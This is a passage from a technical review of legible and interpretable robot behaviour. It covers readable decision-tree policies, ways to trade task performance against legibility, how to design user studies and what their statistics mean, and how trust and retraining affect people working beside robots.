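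The questions do not fit the tree in the same paper either, because that tree first tests feature 13, which the questions leave out. They do fit the tree in an earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), where the values above lead to action 7. A different method produced that tree, using only 36 selected states for this game. The earlier version reported on 30 people, all trained in reinforcement learning.

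The 2026 paper presents accuracy, response times and trust ratings only as charts, with no averages or significance tests in the text. Every participant used the same tree, so even perfect answers would not show that the tree helped more than another kind of rule would. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after answering the four questions, and those ratings have no comparison either.

### Does reading the rule help people predict motion?

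The closest evidence comes from Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*. They showed 231 people online a one-minute video of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway. Participants watched four 8-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, then answered the same questions again with the car's rule in front of them. Each person saw the rule as a tree, a program, a paragraph of text or a simplified text. All four formats described the same policy, a three-level tree that a person had written.

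After adjusting for first-round scores, people answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly with the tree than with the paragraph, and about 1.3 more than with the simplified text. Yet they rated the simplified text more useful than the tree. The tree's advantage over the simplified text was smaller among people with little experience of computer science, who are probably more like the people a robot will meet. Trust did not differ significantly between formats. Pierson, in *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, likewise found that reported trust did not directly track how well people did.

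So the format of a rule affects how well people predict motion. It is less certain that having a rule is better than having none, because no group answered the questions twice without seeing a rule, and watching the same clips again might improve predictions by itself. Participants could also take their time and replay the introductory video.

A real robot is harder to predict for two reasons. First, people can't see the robot's measurements. Someone who thinks they are 1.25 m away may be 1.15 m away according to its sensors, and the rule specifies opposite actions for those distances. Second, the rule specifies one action at a time, but people have to anticipate a whole movement. If a person sways back and forth across the 1.2 m line, the robot will keep stopping and starting, which is hard to foresee from reading line 1.

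### Letting laypeople shape the rule

People may understand a rule better if they helped to write it. In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI, taught a simulated racing car to drive. Half only demonstrated driving with a gamepad, and the system trained an ordinary neural network on their examples. The other half could also type instructions such as "Desired speed is 70." A language model turned these instructions into a small program with named quantities, and training on the demonstrations set the program's numerical weights. Participants could read a summary in English, watch the car drive, and then add or remove instructions and demonstrations.

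The two groups' cars were about equally fast on the track where participants gave demonstrations (average speeds of 51.5 and 49.6 on the task's scale). The group that gave instructions needed 44% less demonstration data (p = .020). Its cars also did 8.1 points better on new tracks and 11.0 points better when the researchers added noise to the controls. The groups rated the two systems as equally usable. Programs that the language model wrote without human instructions did worse, so the participants' instructions contributed to the result.

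Some people used the summary as intended. One person read that the car slowed down when a quantity called "border" indicated a sharp corner, then used the same word in an instruction they wrote for straight roads.

The study did not ask people to predict the car's actions, and its one related result is discouraging. When participants rated how well their car would do on unseen tracks, the two groups' expectations did not differ significantly, even though the instructed cars did better there. The summary may be part of the reason, because it describes which quantities affect which controls and gives some constants, but leaves out the learned weights. A reader can learn from it that the car slows for corners, but not by how much.

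### Teaching a policy through examples

Some policies depend on trade-offs that cannot be written in a few lines. People can learn these policies from examples instead. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested a technique from mathematics teaching in which pupils explain and correct a wrong answer.

Thirty-nine people learned the policies of two robots on small grids. One robot delivered a package and lost points for crossing mud, so people had to infer how long a detour was worth taking to avoid it. Everyone watched demonstrations, took short tests and saw the correct route after a mistake. In the tests, one group predicted the robot's route, another also explained its reasoning, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong routes were common mistakes from an earlier study.

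None of the six hypotheses held. The groups did not differ significantly in how many routes they predicted correctly, either straight away (p = .53) or a day or so later (p = .87), when 30 people returned. The change in scores between the two tests also did not differ significantly between groups (p = .59). Narayan still concludes that explaining and correcting errors improves retention, because those two groups improved slightly while the first group got slightly worse, but with 8 to 12 people per group this could easily be chance.

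People who explained their answers by weighing rewards against drawbacks generally predicted the robot's behaviour best. Telling trainees what the robot is trading off may therefore help, though people who reason this way may simply be better at such puzzles.

### Where a readable rule is useful

Readable rules are best used for inspection before deployment, when an engineer has time to trace each branch, knows what the inputs mean and can change a threshold. Software can help by searching for forbidden cases, such as a state in which a person is within 1.2 m and the robot keeps driving. Kohler and colleagues ran such checks on small networks and found that checking time rose steeply with network size, which is a reason to keep a policy small even if nobody plans to read it.

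Readable rules can also help trained staff. A warehouse worker who sees the same robot every day can learn a four-line rule, and a technician can compare the rule with the robot's logs after an incident.

Readable rules are harder to learn for camera-based robots. No one could understand a rule about raw pixels, and the ReShap features show that compressing the image into 16 numbers doesn't help if the numbers have no meaning. Zhu and colleagues suggest using separate vision models to supply named quantities, such as the position of a lane. This makes the rule readable, but its inputs still come from a network. If the detector misses someone in a wheelchair, the robot will keep driving even though line 1 is correct as written, so the designer has to test the detector separately.

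Passers-by won't stop to read the rule, and even someone who knows it has little time to apply it when a robot comes round a corner. People need the robot's motion to show what it will do. Line 2 of the corridor rule helps, because a robot that moves to the right from 3 m away shows which side it will pass on.

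## Setting the balance between task performance and readability

Each method for making a robot readable has a setting for how much task performance the robot may give up. The setting may be a weight in the reward, a limit on the lost performance, or a rule for when to switch legibility on. Designers can rarely copy it from another project, because it depends on the units of the reward and on how much freedom the task leaves the robot.

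### How bad the most legible policy can be

*Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2020) remarks that a maximally legible policy can be *arbitrarily worse* at the task than the best policy. This means that for any loss you name, there is some task in which the most legible policy loses more. The paper gives no proof, but a small example shows why.

Suppose the arm can either reach straight ahead or sweep across the table and knock over a vase worth $M$. The straight reach has a Q-value of 10 for either cup. The sweep has a Q-value of $10 - M$ if the goal is the right-hand cup and $8 - M$ if it is the left. A softmax observer with a temperature of 1 would be about 50% sure of the right-hand cup after seeing the straight reach and 88% sure after seeing the sweep, whether $M$ is 5 or 5,000. The vase makes the sweep less likely by the same factor for both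 cups, so its value cancels out in Bayes' rule, and a robot that maximises only legibility will knock it over whatever it is worth.

In Miura and Zilberstein's example, a car approaching an intersection speeds up to show an oncoming driver waiting to turn that it will not give way. If legibility is the car's only aim, it may not stop when the car in front of it slows down.

The remark describes the worst case, and legibility typically reduces task performance much less. But it does mean that a robot trained on legibility alone can't be relied on to do the task well.

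### Weights can skip the best compromise

The most common approach is to maximise the return plus $\lambda$ times the legibility. Suppose a robot has three possible policies:

| Policy | Return | Legibility | Total, λ = 40 | Total, λ = 50 | Total, λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.55 | 122 | 127.5 | 133 |
| B | 90 | 0.70 | 118 | 125 | 132 |
| C | 80 | 0.95 | 118 | 127.5 | 137 |

Many designers would want B, but no weight selects it. B beats A only when $\lambda$ is above 67, and it beats C only when $\lambda$ is below 40. As $\lambda$ rises past 50, the choice jumps from A to C and the return drops by 20 points. On a graph of return against legibility, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum never selects a policy below such a line. A designer who raises the weight gradually might wrongly conclude that no compromise exists.

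Other formulas can find B. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for training policies with several aims, tested some of them because weighted sums handle such cases badly. One is the *Tchebycheff* method, which compares each policy with an ideal point made up of the best value for each aim, here (100, 0.95). It chooses the policy whose larger shortfall is smallest. Measured as a share of the full range, A's shortfalls are 0 on return and 1 on legibility, B's are 0.5 and 0.63, and C's are 1 and 0. The method therefore chooses B, whose larger shortfall is 0.63, compared with 1 for A and C. A smoothed version of the method worked most reliably in the benchmark. The ideal point is not known in advance, so the training program has to estimate it during training.

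### Setting a floor

A simpler remedy is to require a return of at least 88 and choose the most legible policy that meets it. This excludes C and selects B, which is more legible than A. Requiring a legibility of at least 0.65 and maximising return also selects B.

Setting a minimum return suits a task with a known requirement, such as a number of deliveries per hour. Setting a minimum legibility score suits a robot whose motion has to warn someone in time, but the legibility score is a proxy, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the observer model. Either way, the designer has to decide how much loss is acceptable, which is easier to discuss with the people who will use the robot than a weight of 50.

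The formal version is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which maximises one expected total while keeping others within limits. The standard solution uses linear programming, with variables for every state the robot can reach. When the state includes the observer's belief, as in the L-MDP, there may be far too many variables. Reinforcement learning programs often enforce a floor by adjusting the weight during training, but this brings back the original problem. The program gets C when the weight is above 50, which breaks the floor, and A when it is below 50, which exceeds the floor. It may alternate between the two and never settle on B. Saving policies throughout training and choosing among them afterwards makes finding B more likely.

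Miura and Zilberstein instead limit the loss at each step. In every state $s$, the robot may only choose an action $a$ for which

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) \le \delta$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best possible expected return from that state and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return if the robot takes action $a$ and then acts optimally. If a run lasts at most 20 steps, $\delta = 0.6$ limits the total loss to 12, so a robot that could earn 100 earns at least 88 on average.

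This rule is easy to apply but stricter than a minimum for the total. A swing that loses 5 on the first move and nothing afterwards breaks the rule, although the total loss is well below 12 and the observer learns most from early moves. The rule can also be too lax. If the robot loses 0.5 per step by waiting and nothing ends the run, it may wait forever.

Robots that plan can limit the cost of their plans directly. The search method in *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) generates every loop-free plan up to a cost limit, then searches them for more explicable ones. It cannot only extend the most promising partial plan, because a plan's score is the share of its actions that people find explicable, and one odd action at the end lowers that share.

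### Tossing a coin between two policies

B is the right choice only if the robot must follow one fixed policy. If the robot tosses a fair coin before each run to choose between A and C, its average return is 90 and its average legibility is 0.75, which beats B. If the average return must be at least 88, the robot could choose C 60% of the time and reach an average legibility of 0.79. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this kind of random choice between policies a *mixture policy*. The robot may not need a second complete policy. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for tasks scored by long-run average cost, randomising in a single state is enough to reach any point between two neighbouring best policies.

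This explains why *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) can prove that weighted sums find every best compromise when policies may randomise. B is no longer a best compromise once the mixture is available. A weight of 50 still doesn't determine which mixture to use, because every mixture scores 127.5 at that weight.

The averages are misleading for a robot that works near people, because no single run has a legibility of 0.75. Half the time, the person sees policy A and can do little better than guess between two cups. Someone who already knows the goal can't tell which motion the robot will make. With the 60% mixture, most runs also earn only 80, below the floor.

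Randomising is worst when one outcome is dangerous. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the example of a dam policy with some chance of opening the gates and flooding a nearby town, which is unacceptable however good its other outcomes are. Near people, a fixed policy such as B is usually better, even though its average is lower.

### Using legibility only where people need it

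A robot can also choose its motion according to the scene. Suppose 30% of scenes are ambiguous, and the robot uses C in those and A in the rest. If A and C each earn the same return in both kinds of scene, the average return is 94, higher than B's, and people get the most legible motion whenever they need it. The rule depends on something people can see, unlike a coin toss, so a regular colleague could learn when to expect a swing.

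Jacquet Crétides and colleagues' method, which uses added networks and an ellipse test, works this way. The rule needs some margin, because a robot near the boundary between clear and ambiguous cases could switch styles repeatedly during one motion. A designer can prevent this by fixing the style at the start of the motion or by setting a higher threshold for switching legibility on than for switching it off.

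A robot can also learn the balance from examples. *Learning Human-Aware Strategies for Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, trains a network that scores legibility and predictability separately. Its demonstrations come from a planner that blends the two, so the network learns when the planner favours each. The trained robot did better than the baseline models at intersections, when sidestepping and when passing close to people. But because a planner produced the examples, the learned balance reflects the judgement of the planner's designers more than that of pedestrians.

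When a robot and a person share a task, there may be no need to set a balance. *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* rewarded the pair's joint result in a button-pressing experiment, so an exaggerated motion increased the reward only if it saved the person more time than it added to the robot's motion.

### Teams in which only the leader is legible

In the 2025 simulations by Faria and colleagues, a mixed team of one legible leader and one task-optimal follower usually collected food faster than two optimal robots. On the 5 by 5 and 8 by 8 grids, the mixed team was about one step faster (38 against 39 and 54 against 55), and the differences were not significant.

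In the chase after moving prey, a more legible leader did not necessarily improve the team's performance. On the 15 by 15 grid, the follower identified each prey significantly earlier when the leader was legible, but the team needed about 135 steps to catch them all with or without a legible leader. On the 20 by 20 grid, the follower took about 41 steps to identify each prey in both cases. Because signalling gives the prey time to group together, Faria and colleagues suggest that the leader should signal while the prey are scattered and switch to the optimal policy when they start to cluster. They also warn that opponents may use the extra time to organise. The simulated prey could not read the leader's signals, so a real opponent that could read them might do even more damage.

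Liu and colleagues show how sensitive a team's performance can be to the weight on the legibility reward. In their 2024 study, a leader and a follower had to meet at one of four exits from a maze, and only the leader knew which. Without a legibility reward, the follower identified the exit in fewer than 70% of episodes and needed almost half the journey to do so. As the weight rose, the follower's accuracy approached 100% and the time it needed fell by almost half. The team outperformed all the rival methods at a weight of 0.01, but its score fell sharply at 0.1.

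The size of the reward explains why. The paper gives a reward of 1 for finishing and a penalty of 0.1 per move, but the team's average score of 0.89 would then allow only about one move. A penalty of 0.01 fits better, because it implies about 11 moves. Taking the follower from a 25% chance to certainty is worth $\lambda \log 4$ in total. At $\lambda = 0.01$, that equals the penalty for 1.4 moves, so the leader accepts a short detour. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it equals the penalty for 14 moves, which is more than the whole journey takes.

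The rival methods probably had no component for guessing the leader's exit, so comparing against them exaggerates what legibility contributed. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by also running their own method with the legibility weight set to zero. Legibility raised the success rate from 15% to 20% with one learning algorithm and by 10 percentage points with another. With both algorithms, increasing the weight further lowered the success rate again.

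### When people take advantage of a readable robot

People who meet the same robot repeatedly may learn to exploit it. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) studied a self-driving car that had to merge into another driver's lane again and again. If the driver learns that the car always gives way, they may stop letting it in.

The car used a planner and not a learned policy. At each step it simulated 100 possible courses and scored them by

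$$\beta\, C_{\text{infl}} + (1-\beta)\, C_{\text{trust}}$$

where lower is better. The influence cost $C_{\text{infl}}$ is low when the driver is unsure whether the car will yield, and the trust cost $C_{\text{trust}}$ is low when the driver is sure that it will. The setting $\beta$ moves the balance between them. Safety and merging were not part of this balance. The planner discarded any course whose expected task cost, plus one standard deviation, exceeded a limit.

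Thirty people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, merging 20 times with each of three versions. One always used $\beta = 0$ and one always used $\beta = 1$. The third switched to $\beta = 1$ if fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded, or if the driver seemed to expect it to yield, and switched back when neither was true.

| Median rating (1–7) | Transparent, β = 0 | Switching | Influence, β = 1 |
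|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Could anticipate the car | 6 | 4 | not given |

Drivers pushed ahead of the transparent car more and more as the merges went on. They yielded significantly more to the switching car, and how much they yielded to it did not differ significantly from how much they yielded to the car that always used influence. But people found the switching car harder to anticipate than the transparent one (p = .003).

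The study does not show that a readable car must perform worse, because its transparent car was also the one that gave way, and no participant met a car that made it clear it was going to merge. Mun and colleagues simulated such a car, and the simulated drivers held it up as much as the yielding one. However, this result follows largely from how they programmed the drivers, who turned aggressive whenever they had been fairly sure about the car for several steps. In Miura and Zilberstein's example, a car speeds up to show it won't give way, which makes it both readable and assertive. Testing a car like that with real drivers would be more useful than finding a better way to keep them uncertain.

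### Three separate costs

"The cost of legibility" can mean lower return, extra training or computing time, or longer and more demanding motion. One can increase without the others. Without discounting, for example, a longer reach for the cup doesn't reduce return.

*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) reports a search program that made plans more explicable and predictable but increased plan cost by about 10%. The table compares this with results from other studies. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

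| Study | Return or success | Training or computing | Motion or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* | – | – | about 10% more costly |
| Persiani and Hellström, package plans, weight 0.01 | – | – | 1.2 times as long |
| Persiani and Hellström, tunnel, λ = 1 | reward 5% lower; crashes up from 1% to 5% | no retraining | – |
| Faria and colleagues, PoL-MDP mazes | – | always finished in 2 hours; L-MDP often did not | – |
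| Enriquez Fernandez and Bird, aircraft | about 1% lower | 4.8 times the steps | – |
| Gong and Zhang, pits | about 2% lower | – | – |
| Jarne Ornia and colleagues, Ant and Walker | no clear loss at the lightest penalty; 60% lower at the heaviest | – | – |
| Jacquet Crétides and colleagues, wheeled robot | success above 98% | small added networks | efficiency 0.77 → 0.47 in ambiguous scenes, 0.61 → 0.85 in clear ones |
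| Liu and colleagues, team maze | score 0.89, against 0.54 for separate learners | 1.3 hours, against 0.2 | – |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods because they measure different kinds of readability with different scores. They show that moderate settings often reduce return by a few per cent, and that high settings can eliminate most of it. Few studies report all three drawbacks. No row includes energy use, although energy may be the first resource a battery-powered robot runs short of.

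Liu and colleagues describe their method as saving time. It trained much faster than most of the neural-network methods they tested, but it took more than six times as long as the simple method in the table.

### Why the cost is sometimes almost nothing

A robot can act legibly with little loss of task performance when the task has many policies that are almost equally good. On the earlier grid with two cups, the arm had ten shortest routes to the right-hand cup, so it could pick a clear route without taking a longer one. The aircraft had similar freedom, because a circle flown slightly off centre earns almost the same reward.

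Even when only one path is best, small departures from it reduce task performance only slightly. The straight path to the right-hand cup in the earlier example is 10.44 units long. Bending it sideways by 1 unit at the middle makes it 1.8% longer, by 2 units 7%, and by 4 units 26%. Doubling a small bend roughly quadruples the extra length, while at first the observer's confidence grows roughly in proportion to the bend. The first small exaggeration therefore gains the most confidence per unit of extra length, which helps to explain why low weights often bring much of the benefit.

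A task with no slack doesn't allow such a favourable trade-off. If a conveyor belt carried the cup away after 22 steps, a swing that takes 24 would lose the entire reward. A narrow doorway, a nearly empty battery or prey that regroup while the leader signals can have the same effect.

Before training anything new, a designer whose policy has Q-values can check whether the robot could make its goal clearer at an acceptable loss in performance. For each ambiguous scene, the designer lists the actions whose Q-values are within that loss of the best one, then uses the observer model to see whether any of them would separate the goals. If none would, a higher legibility weight can make the goal clearer only by exceeding the acceptable loss. A light, a spoken message or a change to the table layout would probably sacrifice less performance.

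## Testing with people and recognising failure

Even if a robot has room to signal its goal and training uses that room well, people nearby may not read the signal. Designers can test whether they do in four stages: computing scores, asking people to guess the goal from part of a motion, having people work beside the robot, and studying repeated use. Each stage costs more than the one before, so it makes sense to fix the problems found in one stage before starting the next.

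### Computed scores

In the first stage, which needs no people, the designer runs the trained policy in a few hundred scenes, including ambiguous ones, and scores it with an observer model. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend reporting the legibility score along with the model's candidate goals and the time it takes to converge on the right one. They measure predictability as the average log-probability per step that the model assigns to the robot's motion. They also propose testing learned policies with blocked views, delays, disturbances and ambiguous goals.

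These scores are good for rejecting policies, and they also reveal when a robot keeps signalling without ever finishing its task. But they can't show that people understand the robot. They are least informative when the same observer model supplied the training reward, because the policy will have learned to exploit that model's mistakes.

A partial remedy is to score the policy with observers it did not train against. In the two-cup example, a detour that left one observer 81% sure left only 50–67% certainty in observers who reasoned less sharply, initially expected the other cup, or sat in the wrong place. If one such change removes most of a policy's score, the policy isn't ready for a user study.

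### Guessing the goal from part of a motion

In the second stage, people watch the beginning of a motion, name the robot's goal and rate their confidence. Each clip should stop early enough that a person in the real situation could still act on their answer. If a reach lasts 2.4 s and a person needs 1 s to redirect their own hand, an answer after 1.4 s is too late to help, so the clip should end by then. The camera should be where people will stand, and the possible answers should include "neither".

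Researchers often let people stop the video when they feel sure, which measures time as well as accuracy. The average score from this method can hide a problem, as Dragan and Srinivasa found in *Generating Legible Motion*. Their most exaggerated path scored about as well as the best one, but its scores fell into two clusters. People either guessed near the start or waited until the end, so the score carried no information about the middle of the motion. The researchers saw the loss of confidence only in their follow-up, which showed everyone exactly the first half. (They print p = 0.45 for the key comparison, but their test statistic of 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom implies about 0.02, so this is probably a misprint.)

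Designers should measure confidence as well as accuracy, because confidence can fall while accuracy rises. In Cohen and colleagues' video study of a four-legged robot, body movements tripled accuracy but lowered average confidence from about 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7. Without a signal, people were fairly confident and usually wrong. Near a moving robot, a confident wrong guess is more dangerous than hesitation, so designers should count such guesses separately.

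This stage shows whether the motion conveys the information, but not whether people would notice it while doing something else, or whether they would act on it.

### How many people to ask

Suppose a designer hopes that legible motion will raise the share of correct guesses at the cut-off from 70% to 85%, and plans to show each motion to a different group. The number of independent answers needed for each motion is

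$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two expected shares. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The result is $7.84 \times 0.3375 / 0.0225 \approx 118$. If each person answers once, the test needs 236 people.

Asking each person about ten scenes is cheaper, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the designer has to multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 1.9, so each motion needs about 224 answers, or 23 people. With $\rho = 0.3$, each motion needs 44 people. A pilot study can give a rough value for $\rho$.

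A small test can still be useful if the designer reports how uncertain the result is. If 40 people answer once each and 34 are right, the share is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%. The designer can conclude that people do better than they would by guessing between two cups, but not that the robot meets a requirement of 80%.

The same arithmetic applies when a study finds no difference. Cohen and colleagues calculated that their study of 210 people had an 80% chance of detecting effects of $f = 0.16$ or more, between small and medium by the usual convention. Their null result for trust therefore makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one. More studies should include this calculation.

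### Working beside the robot

In the third stage, people have their own task and the robot can get in their way. For a moving robot, a good measure is the conflict-resolution time that Goyal and colleagues used in the hallway. It depends on the gap predicted from current velocities. With $\Delta p$ as the robot's position minus the person's and $\Delta v$ as the same difference in velocity, the time to the closest approach is

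$$\tau = \max\left(0,\; -\frac{\Delta p \cdot \Delta v}{\lVert \Delta v \rVert^2}\right)$$

and the predicted gap is $\lVert \Delta p + \tau\,\Delta v \rVert$. The conflict counts as resolved once this gap stays at 0.8 m or more.

Suppose a robot drives up a corridor at 0.3 m/s and a person 4 m ahead, 0.2 m to one side of its line, walks towards it at 1.1 m/s. They are predicted to pass 0.2 m apart in 2.9 s. If the person starts drifting further to that side at 0.3 m/s, the predicted gap rises to 1.03 m and the conflict is over. Goyal and colleagues also estimate each party's share of the avoidance by comparing the outcome at its new velocity with what would have happened at its old one. Here the robot kept its velocity, so its share is zero.

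The person's average acceleration is a simpler measure. Neither measure directly shows that the person understood what the robot was about to do, since an early swerve widens the gap by itself. Researchers can check this by safely stopping the robot in a few encounters and asking the person which side it was about to pass on.

Ratings are a useful supplement, but they can miss differences in behaviour, as they did with the distracted pedestrians in the hallway.

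The designer of a supervised robot should count both the bad moves that people let through and the good moves that they interrupted. In Wang and colleagues' study of robot-arm corrections, people missed more of the robot's mistakes in the first half of the session than in the second (p = .0095). A ten-minute trial could therefore make supervisors look worse than they would be after an hour.

Live tests also correct estimates from simulations. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, legible motion reduced steering effort by 47% in simulation but by 27% on a real robot arm.

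### Repeated use

People may learn to predict a robot whose motion surprised them at first, or grow careless around one they understand. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), tested how much people learn. Twenty-five people watched videos of HERB, the two-armed robot from the earlier experiments, reaching for a bottle in 13 positions on a table. Before and after this training, they imagined how the robot would reach in six test scenes. For each scene, they then watched three motions and chose the one they had expected, or said none matched. Two test scenes came from the training set, two changed the robot's starting pose or added an obstacle, and two used new bottle positions.

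People chose HERB's actual motion 62% of the time before training and 77% after. Choosing at random among the three motions would give 33%. If the 150 answers in each test were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would be about 5 to 25 percentage points. No group took the test twice without training, so practice with the test may explain part of the gain.

That accuracy stopped improving at 77% is more surprising, because the task used a single type of reach, the bottle positions were 15 cm apart, and the researchers had told people to study how the robot moved. In a second experiment, they changed the cost so that HERB moved its shoulder more and its wrist less, the opposite of what people do. Some of that motion never became highly predictable, even after people had seen more than twice as many examples. Designers therefore cannot count on training people to compensate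 for odd motion.

The first experiment took about 50 minutes, so it can't show what happens over weeks. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that novelty wears off in that time, and that single sessions miss people who come to trust the robot too much after many routine handovers. A designer could repeat the goal-guessing test after a week and after a month, with some newcomers each time. If regular users improve but later newcomers do no better than earlier ones, the regular users are learning the robot's habits. If both groups improve, the robot or the test has changed.

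### Signs of failure

| Failure | How it shows | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The policy scores well on the observer model but confuses people | The computed score rises and the share of right guesses does not | Refit the model to people's answers |
| Exaggeration looks like a fault | More people answer "neither", confidence falls, and people guess at once or wait until the end | Cap the departure from the expected path |
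| The motion is clear from one viewpoint only | Accuracy depends on where the viewer stands | Plan for the real viewpoints or add another signal |
| The robot clearly signals an irrelevant intent | People name the intent correctly but act no sooner | Go back to the decision that people have to make |
| Averages hide rare, abrupt recoveries | A few runs have extreme speeds or forces, and people flinch or step back | Report the worst runs and provoke more of them |
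| Retraining changes habits that people had learned | Newcomers do as well as before, but regular users do worse | Compare the old and new policies scene by scene |

Viewpoint is easy to overlook because a video study usually has one camera. Nikolaidis and colleagues showed that viewpoint matters for reaching, and *Legible Robot Pointing* found the same for a robot that points at objects. Optimising the pointing gesture never made it less clear, but how much it helped depended on where the observer was. A gain measured from the best viewpoint will therefore overstate the benefit for observers elsewhere.

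The test should measure what people do as well as what they recognise. The hallway robot that signalled its destination would have passed if testers had asked people only where it was going.

Rare failures need a different kind of search because averages and ordinary user studies can miss them. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 reaches, with a peak acceleration of 1 m/s² in 995 of them and 12 m/s² in the other five. The average peak is 1.06 m/s², which looks fine, but Pagliarani and colleagues warn that one unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials in people's judgement. An ordinary user study with no lunges is also weak evidence that the robot is safe from them. After 300 independent runs without one, the 95% upper limit on the rate is still about 1 in 100, so a robot that makes 300 reaches a day could be lunging three times a day.

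Provoking the failures is more efficient. In simulation, the designer can hide the cup halfway through a reach, delay the camera or push the arm, and record how the policy recovers. People can then watch the most abrupt recoveries on video and say what they think happened. If they can't tell a recovery from a malfunction, the robot needs a simpler fallback, such as stopping and slowly retracing its path.

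### After retraining

A designer may retrain a robot to make it faster or safer, but the people who work with it still expect the old behaviour. Pagliarani and colleagues describe how both the robot and the user's idea of it can change, and not always together. A learned policy may improve while the user's idea of it stays as it was when they first met the robot. The robot can also get worse as its parts wear out, while people's confidence in it grows.

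If people in the familiarisation study gained 15 points of accuracy by learning a robot's particular way of reaching, they could lose that gain if the robot began reaching differently. They might even do worse than newcomers, who have no old habits to unlearn. This is an inference, since the study did not change the robot's motion after people had learned it.

Average scores can hide such a change. Suppose people can read the old policy in 80 of 100 test scenes and the new one in 88, but only 70 of the original 80 are still readable. The total rises by 8, but regular users will misread the robot in 10 scenes where they used to be right. The designer should report the overlap, here 70 out of 80, as well as the total. Scenes near people deserve the most attention, because a robot that used to pass on the right and now passes on the left may collide with someone who still expects it to pass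 on the right.

One way to limit the change is to penalise the new policy during training for departing from the old one:

$$r' = r - \mu\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward and $\mu$ sets how much stability counts. If the old policy kept right 90% of the time in some state, a new policy that does so 85% of the time has a divergence of 0.01, and one that does so 50% of the time has a divergence of 0.51. The penalty is therefore much larger for reversing a behaviour than for changing it slightly.

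The penalty does not distinguish a harmless change in wrist angle from a change in which side the robot passes on. It also preserves bad habits along with good ones, so the designer should switch it off in the states that prompted the retraining. Comparing the two policies' whole motions in the same scenes is a useful check, because small differences at each step can add up to a different route.

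Some changes are worth making even though they break users' habits. The designer can release these changes together instead of a few each week, tell the regular users about them, and let them watch the new behaviour before they work beside the robot. Repeating the goal-guessing test with those users will show whether this introduction was enough.

### Watching a robot that is still learning

If a robot keeps learning in front of people, its behaviour changes without warning. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what people conclude from watching such learning. They first interviewed nine people who watched a simulated character learn to cross a frozen lake. They then showed 34 people online six clips of two simulated robots, taken from early, middle and late in training. One learned to clean up dirt without breaking vases, and the other to push a box of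 medicine towards a patient.

The observers followed the general progress well. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over time. They rated the cleaning robot as ahead early on and behind later, which matched the actual learning curves. Comments that a robot lacked knowledge had almost disappeared by the last clips.

Observers were less reliable at explaining *why* the robots acted as they did. Many of the 816 written answers, which covered the robots' goals, knowledge, decision-making and learning, attributed human-like reasoning to them. In the interviews, one person thought the character wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. Another thought its moves followed a system of one down and one right, then two down and one right. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that people may be reading deliberate strategy into the process.

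The questions may have encouraged this, because they were about a robot's goals and how it made decisions. Participants also didn't have to predict the robot's next move, so the study can't show how much their explanations would mislead them. Such explanations could mislead people when a robot is exploring, because it then tries some actions at random. An onlooker who mistakes a random left turn for a policy will expect it again. Designers can avoid this by having robots explore in simulation or out of hours, and by scheduling any changes to the policy that people see.

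Testers may get more comments if they show the learning process in short clips. In the interviews, people who saw it this way made about three times as many comments as those who saw it in one long video.

### Does readable motion raise trust?

The evidence that readable behaviour raises trust is weak. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, speech and text made the robot far easier to predict. Average trust was just over 5 out of 7 with these signals and about 4.5 with no signal, but the differences were not significant. Similarly, people who filled tea orders beside HERB did not trust its legible motion significantly more than its predictable motion.

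People who do become more comfortable around a robot can become too comfortable. In a third familiarisation experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa found that people were more at ease working or standing next to the robot after learning how it moved, and many then moved closer to it than was safe. The researchers conclude that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it could prevent this. That would be a risky way to keep people at a distance, because they would also lose their warning of what the arm is about to do. It would be better to show them how far the arm can reach and where it has failed. Pagliarani and colleagues similarly propose a structured first session in which people experience the robot's limits before using it unsupervised.

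To find out whether trust is warranted, a tester has to compare it with what the robot can do. Pagliarani and colleagues take three measures from research on automation:

- *Calibration* is how closely trust matches actual capability.
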